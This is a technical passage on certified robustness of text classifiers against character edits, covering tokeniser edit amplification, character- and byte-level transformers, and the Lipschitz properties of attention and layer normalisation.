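### Moved boundaries and changed tokens

How far an edit spreads depends on whether one counts the token boundaries that move or the tokens that change. A tokeniser whose only merge is a + a splits "aaaaaa" into three tokens, aa aa aa. Adding one more a at the front gives aa aa aa a. Every boundary has moved relative to the original letters, so a text editor that stores the position of each token would have to update all of them. The token sequence, however, differs only by the single a added at the end.

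With GPT-2's merge table, one extra character can shift token boundaries arbitrarily far away. The 42nd merge joins l with l, so an extra l can shift the boundaries throughout a run of l's of any length. In OpenAI's newer cl100k and o200k tokenisers and in Llama 3's, the first merge joins two spaces, so an extra space can do the same in a run of spaces.

A certificate in token-edit distance counts only the changed tokens, and their number stays bounded as long as the ordering condition holds. A certificate that compares the two texts position by position would count every position where the shifted tokens differ.

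Without the ordering condition, the number of changed tokens can also grow without limit. Nidhögg gives a table of six merges, in this order:

1. a + a
2. a + b
3. a + ab
4. b + aab
5. aab + b
6. aa + b

The text "aabb", repeated $n$ times, becomes $n$ tokens "aabb". With a "b" added in front, it becomes $n$ tokens "baab" and a final "b". None of the original tokens remain, so one inserted character causes $n+1$ token edits.

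This happens because the last merge produces "aab", which two higher-ranked merges use. After a + a has applied everywhere, the program makes an "aab" in the leftmost block and then returns to those higher-ranked merges. Normally it attaches the b that follows, which gives "aabb". If there is a free b in front, the merge b + aab has priority, so the program attaches that b instead. The b that follows is left over and becomes the free b in front of the next block. The disturbance passes from block to block to the end of the text.

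Tables from ordinary training usually avoid this. GPT-2's 50,000 merges satisfy the ordering condition, and so do the lists that Nidhögg derives for cl100k and o200k. But Llama 3's published merge list breaks the condition at its second merge, which uses a token of three spaces that no earlier merge has produced. Nidhögg also derives an ordered list for Llama 3, but this list gives a different result from the real merging procedure on 110 of 127,744 vocabulary entries. We therefore can't assume that the bound holds for Llama 3.

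### The bound for GPT-2

With 50,000 merges, the formula gives

$$\frac{50{,}001 \times 50{,}002}{2} = 1{,}250{,}075{,}001$$

or about 1.25 billion token edits for one edited symbol. This is useless as it stands. If the 844 characters of the longest AG-News text are all plain letters and punctuation, they make at most 844 tokens, and one edit can't change more than 845. For any text of realistic length, counting its characters gives a far better limit than the theorem.

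Most of the 1.25 billion comes from the assumption that every merge could open a new cluster. In GPT-2's table only 244 merges join two equal tokens. Nidhögg has a refined formula for $r$ such merges,

$$2m+1+rm-\frac{r(r+1)}{2}$$

and with $r=244$ it comes to about 12.3 million. That is a hundred times smaller and still far too large. Nidhögg also describes a procedure that computes the exact maximum for a given table when it is finite, but its cost grows exponentially with the answer and with the length of the longest token. GPT-2's longest merged token has 128 symbols. Working through all 308,816 suitable tables with just five merges on two letters took hours and up to 42 GB of memory.

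These figures also count edits to bytes, since GPT-2's merges operate on bytes. An English letter is one byte, but an emoji can take four, so inserting an emoji may count as four edits.

With GPT-2's table, an edit never changes a token that ends at least 129 bytes before it. The earlier general bound for this distance was 167,515 bytes. No similar bound holds for the text after the edit, as the runs of l's show.

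### WordPiece and unigram

No comparable bound for unigram tokenisers seems to have been published, and a small example shows that none can hold for every vocabulary. Suppose that the tokens are s, t, e, a, b, ab, ba, ta and be. Let t, a and b on their own be rare, and the other six equally probable. The most probable segmentations of two strings that differ in one letter are then:

| Text | Tokens |
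|---|---|
| sabababe | s, ab, ab, ab, e |
| tabababe | ta, ba, ba, be |

Every other way to cut either string needs at least one of the rare tokens and has a lower probability. Replacing s with t therefore changes every token, however often "ab" repeats. WordPiece's longest-match rule gives the same two results, so it has no general bound either. Byte-pair encoding with an ordered table does have a bound, because a fixed number of merges can spread a change only a limited distance.

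Real vocabularies are much larger, and real texts rarely repeat two letters for long, so the example is weak evidence about typical amplification. But it means a proof for BERT or T5 can't rely on the algorithm alone.

### Cutting the text into words first

Most tokenisers first cut a text into short pieces, roughly words, and then tokenise each piece separately. GPT-2's tokeniser separates runs of letters, digits, other symbols and whitespace, and makes contraction endings such as 's their own pieces. A run of letters, digits or symbols can include one leading space.

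This confines most changes to the word with the typo and gives a bound that holds for all three algorithms. If the affected pieces have $p$ characters before the edit and $q$ after it, the edit changes at most $\max(p, q)$ tokens, because every token contains at least one character. Inserting a 2 into " elections", with its leading space, gives 11 characters, so at most 11 tokens change. This bound replaces the earlier one of 1.25 billion and doesn't require knowledge of the merge table. For a byte-level tokeniser like GPT-2's, characters outside plain English must be counted in bytes.

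Edits to spaces affect two words at once. Deleting the space between "next" and "president" makes GPT-2 tokenise "nextpresident" as one piece. The two original pieces have 15 characters, including their leading spaces, so at most 15 tokens can change. Inserting a space into a word splits it into two pieces, and the limit is counted the same way.

The bound is weak where pieces are long. Berglund and van der Merwe point out that Thai, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and that programmers often strip unnecessary spaces from code. Nidhögg notes that a piece can be arbitrarily long, so cutting at spaces doesn't by itself limit how many tokens an edit can change in all texts. The widely used Hugging Face version of BERT's tokeniser does have a limit, because it turns any word of more than 100 characters into a single unknown token. One edit can affect at most two words, so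 it changes no more than about 200 tokens in any text.

The cutting step can also spread a change by itself. The cl100k tokeniser, which OpenAI made for GPT-4, cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789. Adding a 0 in front changes the groups to 012, 345, 678 and 9. None of the three original groups remains, and a longer number would lose more groups.

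These cases are rare in English news or film reviews. There, one changed character alters a finite number of tokens, usually no larger than the length of a word or two. The tokeniser is therefore not the barrier it is said to be in the argument against transformers, but it does increase the computation needed for certification.

### From a token radius to a character radius

Suppose that a transformer has a certificate at the level of tokens, for example from random deletion, with a radius of $R$ token edits for a given text. Suppose also that one character edit never causes more than $A$ token edits. Then $k$ character edits cause at most $kA$ token edits, and the prediction is safe whenever $kA \le R$. The certified radius in characters is

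$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{R}{A} \right\rfloor$$

With an amplification of 11, the token radius must be at least 11 to cover one typo and 22 to cover two, so a text with a token radius of 10 gets no character certificate. The radius has to be divided by 11 rather than by 3.7, the highest average in the noise measurements, because the edit that flips the prediction may be one that changes 11 tokens.

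The token-level certificate also has to cover insertions and deletions, since the typo in "e2lection" turns one token into six.

The formula assumes that $A$ holds at every step, including for texts that already contain some of the edits. For a single edit, one can instead compute $A$ exactly for a given text by running the tokeniser on every neighbour of the text and taking the largest change. The tokeniser, unlike a large transformer, is fast enough for this, and it only has to redo the pieces that the edit touches.

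Trying all neighbours isn't feasible for two or more edits, but we can still bound the token edits by adding up word lengths instead of multiplying the single-edit bound by the number of edits. Two letters inserted into " elections" leave 12 characters, so they cause at most 12 token edits in total, rather than 22. Edits in different words add up, so an attacker with $k$ edits would spread them over the longest words or delete the spaces between them, and the bound has to allow for both.

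Certifying words instead of tokens may be more efficient. If a word is any stretch of text between spaces, replacing, inserting or deleting a character inside it is one word substitution, however many tokens the word is split into. Adding or removing a space counts as two word edits, because one word becomes two or two become one. The amplification from characters to words is therefore at most 2 for any tokeniser that processes the text on each side of a space separately. A word-level certificate with a radius of $R$ then covers $\lfloor R/2 \rfloor$ character edits. The certificate must allow words to be inserted and deleted, and it must allow any string as a replacement, not just synonyms from a list, since a typo can turn a word into almost anything.

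Both routes depend on how large a radius the certificate for tokens or words can reach. A model that reads characters directly avoids the conversion, which raises the separate question of how well transformers perform without a tokeniser.

### Training on random segmentations

Another approach is to make the model less sensitive to how the tokeniser cuts a word. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) study this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. Their attacker can change only how the text is cut into tokens, for example by using "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" in place of "revolution". This requires access to the model's token input, which someone who only types text doesn't have.

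As a defence, Steger and colleagues train the model on randomly chosen segmentations. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones, so it can't reach every segmentation. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because it would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore add methods that draw uniformly from all segmentations with a given number of splits. One of them, Uniform-K, applies this to the entire text and can also move token boundaries.

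After ordinary fine-tuning on questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends with an o, a Llama model with one billion parameters answered 94.0% correctly with the usual tokens. Random segmentations lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points, and a search for the most harmful segmentation lowered it to 6.1%. After training with Uniform-K, the model lost no accuracy under random segmentations and answered 69.6% correctly under the search.

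The last figure is an adversarial accuracy, so a better search could lower it. Starting the search from a random segmentation instead of the usual one lowered a smaller model's accuracy, in one case from 71% to 67%.

Steger and colleagues also give a theoretical bound for a transformer with one layer. It limits the average change in output, over all texts, when an attacker makes up to $k$ token edits:

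$$\gamma=\sqrt{2}\,\|W\|\left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^2 C_1C_2\sqrt{k}$$

Here $W$ is the embedding table and $d$ the length of each embedding, while $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the sizes of the other weights. The proof represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1. Replacing one token moves its column by $\sqrt 2$, and replacing $k$ tokens moves the whole input by at most $\sqrt{2k}$. The embedding table multiplies this distance by at most $\|W\|$, and the remaining factors bound the effect of the rest of the network, assuming the embeddings stay within a fixed range.

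This argument has a gap, because it treats $k$ token edits as $k$ replaced columns. A new segmentation usually changes the number of tokens. If the first word of a text goes from one token to three, every later token moves two places along, so nearly all the columns can differ after a few edits. The published statement of the theorem also leaves out the number of tokens, but the constant $C_1$ in the proof includes it, so the bound grows with the length of the text.

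Even a repaired version wouldn't certify a classifier against typos. It bounds an average over texts, whereas certifying a text requires comparing the largest possible change for that text with its margin. The bound also covers only different segmentations of an unchanged string, so it excludes a typo such as "e2lection" for "election".

Training on random segmentations might still help with typos in practice, since it exposes the model to fragmented words. Steger and colleagues tested this by training a 50-million-parameter model from scratch. With ordinary tokenisation at test time, its accuracy on questions with keyboard errors rose from 29% to 41%, and on historical spellings from 35% to 50%. Its accuracy on colloquial variants fell from 43% to 35%, and overall from 37.5% to 36.2%. The groups of questions appear to be small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

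## Whether transformers can classify text read character by character

When a transformer reads raw characters, changing one character changes only one embedding, so token amplification disappears. The second premise is that such a transformer would classify text badly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues support this with one example, the film-review task in Long Range Arena, a 2020 benchmark from Google researchers. A standard transformer classified only 64% of those reviews correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

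### The Long Range Arena task

In *Long Range Arena*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) compare more computationally efficient variants of attention on long inputs. In one of their six tasks, the model classifies an IMDB review as positive or negative. They feed it the bytes of the review instead of words or subword tokens, to make the input longer and the task harder. In plain English text, one byte is one character. They run each model with inputs of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 bytes, cutting or padding the reviews to fit, and report its best score.

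All the models have six layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. They start from random weights and learn only from the 25,000 labelled training reviews. Training lasts 20,000 steps of 32 reviews each, or about 26 passes over the data. Tay and colleagues excluded pretraining, which is earlier training on unlabelled text, so that it would not affect their comparison of architectures.

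The table shows the scores of their models and of four later designs, in percent. All of them learned from the labels alone.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | standard attention | 64.27 |
| Linear Transformer | cheaper attention | 65.90 |
| Performer | cheaper attention | 65.40 |
| BigBird | cheaper attention | 64.02 |
| Longformer | cheaper attention | 62.85 |
| Reformer | cheaper attention | 56.10 |
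| Linformer | cheaper attention | 53.94 |
| S4 (2022) | state-space | 86.82 |
| S5 (2023) | state-space | 89.31 |
| SPADE (2022) | state-space and attention | 90.69 |
| MEGA (2022) | moving average and attention | 90.43 |

A *state-space model* reads a text in order and keeps a running summary $x_n$, which it updates with each new input $u_n$:

$$x_n = Ax_{n-1} + Bu_n, \qquad y_n = Cx_n$$

Substituting the first equation into itself gives $y_n = CBu_n + CABu_{n-1} + CA^2Bu_{n-2} + \dots$, which is a convolution over the current character and all earlier ones. If the weights shrink geometrically with distance, the sum of their norms stays below a fixed limit however long the text is. LipsLev's bound for substitutions would then cover this layer, but the model's other layers would need their own bounds.

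These scores are now out of date, but for several years a gap of more than 20 points made transformers look unsuited to the task. The gap has several possible explanations. A transformer of this design may be unable to represent a good character-level classifier, it may be able to represent one but not learn it from 25,000 labels, or it may need more computation than anyone wants to use on such long inputs. Tay and colleagues mention that the same models, without pretraining, score in the high 80s on IMDB when they read words, which suggests that the architecture is not the problem.

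### Pretraining on the same reviews

In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) repeated the experiment with an extra stage before training on the labels. They hid 15% of the characters in the training reviews and trained the transformer to fill them in. They call this *self-pretraining* because it uses no text beyond the task's own training set.

The transformer's accuracy rose from 64.27% to 89.27% with training to predict hidden characters, and to 88.81% with training to predict the next character instead. The network had the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size as the original, and Amos and colleagues list feed-forward layers only half as wide. They did change how the network produces its answer, by averaging over all positions instead of reading the result from one special position. But the size of the gain makes it unlikely that this architecture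 can't do the task.

They also trained a version with *rotary embeddings*, which encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so each dot product depends on the distance between two characters. This version reached 79.08% from labels alone and 91.02% after self-pretraining. A better setup had therefore closed more than half of the original gap to S4 before any pretraining.

Self-pretraining takes extra computation, which could itself explain the gain. To check this, Amos and colleagues fixed the total at 30 passes over the data and varied how many of them trained the model to fill in hidden characters.

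| Share of passes for self-pretraining | Transformer | S4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.08 | 87.51 |
| 20% | 90.20 | 89.50 |
| 40% | 90.56 | 89.10 |
| 60% | 90.65 | 88.87 |

Six passes of self-pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy by 11 points and S4's by 2, which put the transformer slightly ahead.

The shortage of labels explains this well. Across their tasks, Amos and colleagues found that most models trained from scratch reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data while their accuracy on new data stopped improving, so the models could fit the labels but learned the wrong patterns. Each review has only one label to learn from, but hiding 15% of a 2,000-character review gives the model 300 characters to predict, or 7.5 million per pass over 25,000 reviews of that length.

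Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, showed that the extra training doesn't need a separate stage. They trained a transformer to classify reviews and fill in hidden characters at the same time, adding the two losses. It scored 90.33%, compared with 69.73% without the loss for hidden characters. The lower score is nine points below the baseline Amos and colleagues report for a transformer with rotary embeddings, so scores from training on labels alone also depend heavily on the details of training.

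Position encoding mattered as much as the extra loss. A model with a separately learned vector for each position reached only 64.49% accuracy, even though it also learned to fill in hidden characters. Recognising "awful" anywhere in a review requires information about which letters are next to each other. Rotary embeddings provide this directly, whereas a model with learned position vectors has to learn it from the data.

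### A task that hardly needs attention

Tay and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether models can connect distant parts of a text. As evidence that the tasks require this, they measured the distances over which their trained transformers attended to other positions, and found that they were large. But the transformer they measured on the review task classified only 64% of reviews correctly, so it may have attended to distant positions because it hadn't learned which positions were relevant.

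To test whether a classifier needs distant context, Miralles-González and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network with windows of seven characters, so that each final vector depends on at most 12 characters to either side. It scored 90.61%, slightly more than their transformer. Most reviews evidently contain enough positive or negative words and short phrases for a model to classify them without relating one sentence to another.

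This fits with the success of designs that favour nearby characters. In *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) narrowed the gap on Long Range Arena by building smoothness and locality into attention.

The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against character-level transformers, but it also gives little reason to want one. On these reviews, a certified transformer would have to beat a convolutional network that is already just as accurate and much easier to analyse. LipsLev's best IMDB network classifies 74.57% of reviews correctly, which is more than the original transformer but 16 points less than the convolutional network without a Lipschitz constraint. Some of that difference arises because LipsLev's network has one layer instead of four and was trained differently.

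### The cost of longer inputs

Attention compares every position with every other, so an input four times as long needs 16 times as many comparisons. Tay and colleagues timed the standard transformer at 8.1 training steps per second on inputs of 1,000 bytes and 1.4 on inputs of 4,000. Its memory use grew from 0.85 to 9.48 GB per device. At 4,000 bytes, Performer, which approximates attention, completed 8.0 steps per second and used 1.06 GB.

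The computation and memory that attention needs are no longer a serious obstacle for a classifier of this size. Newer implementations avoid most of the memory use by recomputing the pairwise attention weights instead of storing them all. Amos and colleagues limited each stage of training on the review task to 24 hours on a single graphics card.

The drawback is more noticeable in large language models. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models that read bytes and others that read subword tokens. The byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. Reading bytes takes more computation per sentence, which improves predictions, but using that computation for a larger subword model improves them more.

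Longer inputs are a particular problem for certificates that require many runs of the model on each text, because each run takes longer and the number of runs stays the same or grows.

### Pretrained character and byte models

Google researchers pretrained character-level transformers soon after Long Range Arena appeared. CANINE reads Unicode characters, as *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes, and ByT5 reads raw bytes. CANINE shortens the sequence before most of its processing, while ByT5 keeps every byte. According to *A Pilot Study of Autocompleting Tokenizers* (2026), ByT5 showed that a purely byte-level model could be competitive across many languages. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) describes ByT5 as robust to character noise but does not claim that it is robust to deliberately chosen edits.

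In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to larger models, training byte-level models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes. They report that their architecture, BLT, matched models with tokenisers and was more robust. BLT groups bytes before most of the processing, which limits the computation needed.

Amos and colleagues also tried converting a model pretrained on tokens in 2023. They fed the reviews as characters to Pythia, a language model with 70 million parameters, and trained it on the labels. It reached 83.41%, compared with 69.29% for the same network starting from random weights. Their own transformer reached 91.02% after self-pretraining on the characters of the reviews.

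By November 2026, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had converted a far larger model to byte input with much smaller losses. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), they started from Qwen3.8-27B, a language model from China with 27 billion parameters. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, keeping the 256 single bytes and some special symbols, and left its internal layers as they were. They then continued training it for about 179 hours on eight graphics processors.

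Answering multiple-choice questions is a form of classification. Without a written reasoning stage, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult questions from many subjects, fell from 79.4% to 78.1%, which is within the statistical uncertainty. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, it fell from 88.1% to 83.4%. The converted model needed 6.5 times as long to read a 64-kilobyte Chinese text, and the full set of evaluations took 36 hours instead of less than 8.

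Byte models are also much better at working with individual letters. On CUTE, a test with tasks such as inserting or deleting a letter, the converted model scored 84.0% and the original 75.2%. The byte models of Wang and colleagues scored above 99% at every size, while their subword models scored between 70% and 81%. But a model that can notice a changed letter may not ignore it when choosing a class, so it could do well on CUTE and still classify a review differently because of one typo.

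Both recent studies use models that alternate three recurrent layers with one ordinary attention layer. They show that large modern models can read plain bytes, but they are less direct evidence about the standard transformer in the premise.

### Patches bring back amplification

Many byte models need less computation because they group bytes into *patches*. In the usual design, described in *Scratchpad Patching* (2026), a small encoder reads the bytes and a grouping step combines neighbouring ones into patches. The largest part of the model then processes one vector per patch, and a final part converts the results back to bytes. The grouping step does much the same job as a tokeniser, and changing one character can move the patch boundaries.

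The simplest rule is to cut the text into patches of fixed length. With four characters per patch and underscores for spaces, adding an x to the front of "the film was good" has this effect:

| Text | Patches |
|---|---|
| the film was good | the_, film, _was, _goo, d |
| xthe film was good | xthe, _fil, m_wa, s_go, od |

This model has no tokeniser, yet its amplification grows with the length of the text. The same thing happens to long numbers in cl100k, but in this model it affects any text.

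Other models set the boundaries differently. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the main types, and the last column of the table shows how each one affects a certificate.

| Rule for patches | Example | Patches that one character edit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | MEGABYTE | all patches after an insertion |
| Spaces | SpaceByte | at most two, if only spaces mark boundaries |
| Difficulty of predicting the next byte | BLT | no known general limit |
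| Learned with the rest of the model | H-Net | no known general limit |

BLT uses a small byte model to estimate the entropy, or uncertainty, of its prediction for the next byte. In one version, a new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2 bits and a typo raises the entropy at some position from 1.99 to 2.01, a new patch starts there and the main part of the model receives an extra patch. This position may be some distance after the typo because the small model's estimates depend on earlier bytes.

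The margin argument could in principle apply to these boundaries too. If one edit can change each estimate by at most 0.1 bits, it can't change any boundary decision more than 0.1 bits from the threshold. But a long text has many boundary decisions, and some will probably be close to the threshold. A certificate would have to hold for every combination of boundaries that those close decisions allow.

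*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H-Net, which learns where to divide its input into groups as the rest of the network trains. Gradients can therefore guide the grouping, which answers the objection that ordinary tokenisers aren't differentiable. But each position still either starts a new group or doesn't, and a small change in the input can switch it from one to the other.

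Plain byte models such as ByT5 and the converted Qwen avoid the problem because they have no grouping step. One character edit changes at most four bytes, so the amplification is at most four for any text. Wang and colleagues add information about short runs of bytes to each embedding, which raises this bound somewhat. If each embedding depends on a window of $n$ bytes, one edit can change up to $n$ embeddings. That limit doesn't depend on the length of the text, as with the windows of a convolution.

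Plain byte models also seem to learn a kind of grouping by themselves. Wang and colleagues had a billion-parameter model copy strings of words written without spaces. In its middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words. They then made 7 of its 28 layers work on averages of about four bytes each, without retraining, and its performance hardly changed. Unlike the patches in BLT, the groups in the unmodified model come from attention weights, which change gradually as the vectors change. A certificate therefore needs a bound for attention but not a separate one for the grouping.

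### Accurate models are still hard to certify

The second premise is true of small transformers that learn from labels alone. LipsLev trains its certified networks the same way, without pretraining, so replacing its convolution with attention and changing nothing else would probably give poor accuracy, even without a Lipschitz constraint.

Pretraining solves the accuracy problem but does not limit the Lipschitz constant. A pretrained transformer could have the same problem as the accurate SST-2 network whose constant was so large that LipsLev verified none of its predictions.

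An obvious experiment would be to pretrain a transformer that already has a Lipschitz constraint. Self-pretraining makes this practical, since on the film reviews it needs only the training set and a few extra passes. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for character edits. Pretraining might help less than it does for ordinary transformers, because filling in a hidden character often depends on a single neighbouring letter, and the constraint limits that sensitivity. It might still help if the model learned to recognise words during pretraining and needed only small changes to classify them.

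## Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Reading characters removes the tokeniser but leaves the attention layers. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. According to the third premise, the product of the Lipschitz constants of a transformer's layers therefore can't be finite. Whether that follows depends on which vectors can reach an attention layer, and in a working model those vectors are bounded.

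### The attention formula

An attention layer receives a text as $n$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one for each token or character. It first computes a score for every pair of positions:

$$u_{ij}=\frac{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

$Q$ and $K$ are matrices that the model learns in training. $Qx_i$ is the query of position $i$, and $Kx_j$ is the key of position $j$. Both have $k$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ keeps the scores from growing with that number. A softmax then turns the scores of position $i$ into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the vectors, multiplied by a third learned matrix $V$:

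$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{e^{u_{i1}}+\dots+e^{u_{in}}},\qquad f_i=V\,(P_{i1}x_1+\dots+P_{in}x_n)$$

We can combine the first two matrices into $A=Q^\top K/\sqrt{k}$, so the score is $x_i^\top A\,x_j$. Every BERT attention layer has twelve heads, which run this computation in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer then uses one more matrix to combine their results.

Most of these steps have a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying by $V$ stretches a change by at most $\|V\|$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* shows that the softmax has a constant of exactly ½, correcting the value of 1 in earlier work. But attention also multiplies its inputs by one another. A change in $x_i$ is multiplied by $x_j$ in the score, and the resulting change in the weight is multiplied by $x_j$ again in the average. Attention can therefore get steeper without limit as its inputs grow, as $x^2$ does.

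### The variance in the derivative

The proof is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number. Let $V=1$ and let the score be $a\,x_ix_j$. The derivative of the output at position $i$ with respect to the input at the same position is then

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=P_{ii}+a\,P_{ii}\,x_i(x_i-f_i)+a\,\mathrm{Var}_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j^2-f_i^2$$

The first term appears because $x_i$ is one of the numbers in the average. The other two come from changes in the weights. $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of an input drawn with probabilities $P_{ij}$. The variance term arises because a small increase $\delta$ in $x_i$ changes the score of each $x_j$ by $a\,x_j\delta$. For positive $a$, this shifts weight from inputs below the average to inputs above it, so the output rises, and it rises faster when the inputs are more spread out.

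When $x_i = 0$, all its scores are 0, so every input gets the same weight, $1/n$, however far apart the inputs lie. The middle term vanishes, and the derivative is $1/n$ plus $a$ times the ordinary variance of the inputs. That variance can be arbitrarily large, so the derivative is unbounded.

For example, take $a=1$ and the three inputs $0$, $s$ and $-s$. Their variance is $2s^2/3$, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first input is

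$$\frac{2s^2}{3}+\frac13$$

This is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. Whatever Lipschitz constant someone proposes, a large enough $s$ exceeds it.

The slope is this steep only over a short distance. With $s=100$, moving the first input from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5, about 5,750 times as far. Moving the input to 0.05 brings the output to 99.3. After that the output can hardly rise further, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest input. The Lipschitz bound doesn't account for this ceiling, because it is the steepest slope multiplied by the whole length of the change.

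Kim and colleagues prove the same result for vectors of any length and every $p$-norm, with a covariance matrix replacing the variance. It also holds for layers with several heads. As a check, they searched for inputs that maximise the derivative of a trained attention layer, and the derivative kept growing throughout the search.

### Why bias terms don't help

The proof uses an input of 0, whose query is also 0. Many models, including BERT, add a learned constant called a bias to each query and key, but this only moves the zero query to another input. If the query is $x_i+3$, it is 0 at $x_i=-3$, and the weights are equal there. With the other two inputs still at $10$ and $-10$, the derivative is 69, compared with 67 without the bias. Kim and colleagues show that in higher dimensions, some input still makes the query 0 whenever $Q$ has full rank, which almost all matrices do.

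A bias on the keys has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query and softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

### Real inputs are bounded

The theorem covers every possible sequence of vectors, including sequences that no text produces. A vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings have a maximum norm. Position information is also bounded in a model with a maximum text length, so the inputs to the first attention layer are bounded. Kim and colleagues note that attention, like any continuously differentiable function, has a Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded set.

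In later layers, *layer normalisation* keeps the vectors bounded. This step subtracts from each vector the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{norm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Before multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$, the normalised vector has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, which is 27.7 for BERT's 768 entries. The original transformer normalises after each attention layer, and newer ones normalise before it. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the next attention layer receives normalised vectors in both designs.

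Normalisation rules out inputs like $0$, $s$ and $-s$ with ever larger $s$, but a limited version of the problem remains. Take three vectors of length $R$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ point in opposite directions and $x_1$ is at right angles to both. Let $V=I$ and $A=-I$. The first position's score with itself is $-R^2$ and its other two scores are 0, so it splits its attention almost evenly between $x_2$ and $x_3$. If $x_1$ tilts slightly towards $x_2$, the weight shifts towards $x_3$, and the output moves about $R^2$ times as far as $x_1$ did. For $R=27.7$, this is a factor of about 768 in a single layer.

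Normalisation can also magnify tiny differences, because it divides a vector's entries by their standard deviation, which is small when the entries are nearly equal. For example, it turns (1, 1.001) into (−1, 1) and (1.001, 1) into (1, −1), so the output moves 2,000 times as far as the input. Only $\varepsilon$ limits this effect. If all entries of $\gamma$ are 1, the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is a million for the $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-12}$ in BERT's standard configuration. If changes are measured by their largest entry instead, Kim and colleagues' general bound, which they describe as loose, is about 768 million for the same values.

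Vectors with nearly equal entries may be rare in practice, but a certificate has to exclude them for every text in the neighbourhood. A similar problem affects a shortcut that Castin and colleagues suggest for RMSNorm, which only rescales each vector to a fixed length. They absorb $\gamma$ into the attention matrices and apply their attention bound for vectors of length 1. That covers the attention step, but the rescaling can be arbitrarily steep near the zero vector, so a bound on both steps needs another factor for the rescaling.

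### A finite constant can still be useless

A transformer that normalises the input of every attention layer has a finite Lipschitz constant for texts of a fixed length, because each of its steps has one on the inputs it receives. The theorem that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't imply that the product of the layers' constants is infinite in a deployed model.

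A finite Lipschitz constant can still be too large to certify anything. If a text classifier's scores are probabilities, its margin always lies between −1 and 1, so no edit can change it by more than 2, and 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. But because the margin is at most 1, dividing it by 2 and rounding down gives every such classifier a certified radius of 0. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about bounded inputs, where knowing that a constant exists is unhelpful if it may be very large.

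### How the constant grows with length and size

Several papers bound the constant when every vector has length at most $R$. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, treat the vectors as a cloud of particles and measure the distance between two clouds by how far one has to move the particles to turn one into the other. They prove that attention is Lipschitz in this distance if the inputs are bounded. Castin and colleagues give a bound of this type, based on later work:

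$$L\le\|V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}$$

It has the advantage of not depending on the length of the text, but it grows more than exponentially with $R$.

Castin and colleagues prove another bound, which depends on the number of vectors $n$ but grows far more slowly with their size:

$$L\le\sqrt3\,\|V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n}$$

The distance between two sequences here is the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all positions. The theorem's main statement has $4n+1$ in place of $n+1$, but the proof in the appendix gives the smaller value. For the inputs 0, 100 and −100, the bound is 34,641, about five times the actual slope of 6,667. The same bound holds for masked attention, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions, as in GPT-2.

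The square root of the length arises because all $n$ positions can put nearly all their attention on the same vector. If that vector moves by 1, each of the $n$ outputs moves by about 1, so the output as a whole moves by about $\sqrt{1^2+\dots+1^2}=\sqrt n$.

Castin and colleagues also prove that no bound can avoid this growth for texts of realistic length. Their worst cases consist of one vector and $n-1$ identical copies of another, chosen so that every position attends almost entirely to the odd one out. The slope there is at least

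$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)e^{-2\gamma R^2}}$$

where $V$ is the identity and $\gamma$ now stands for a number computed from the eigenvalues of $A$. In BERT and GPT-2, $\gamma R^2$ is between about 100 and 1,000. The exponential is then so small that the denominator is practically 1 for any text that could ever exist.

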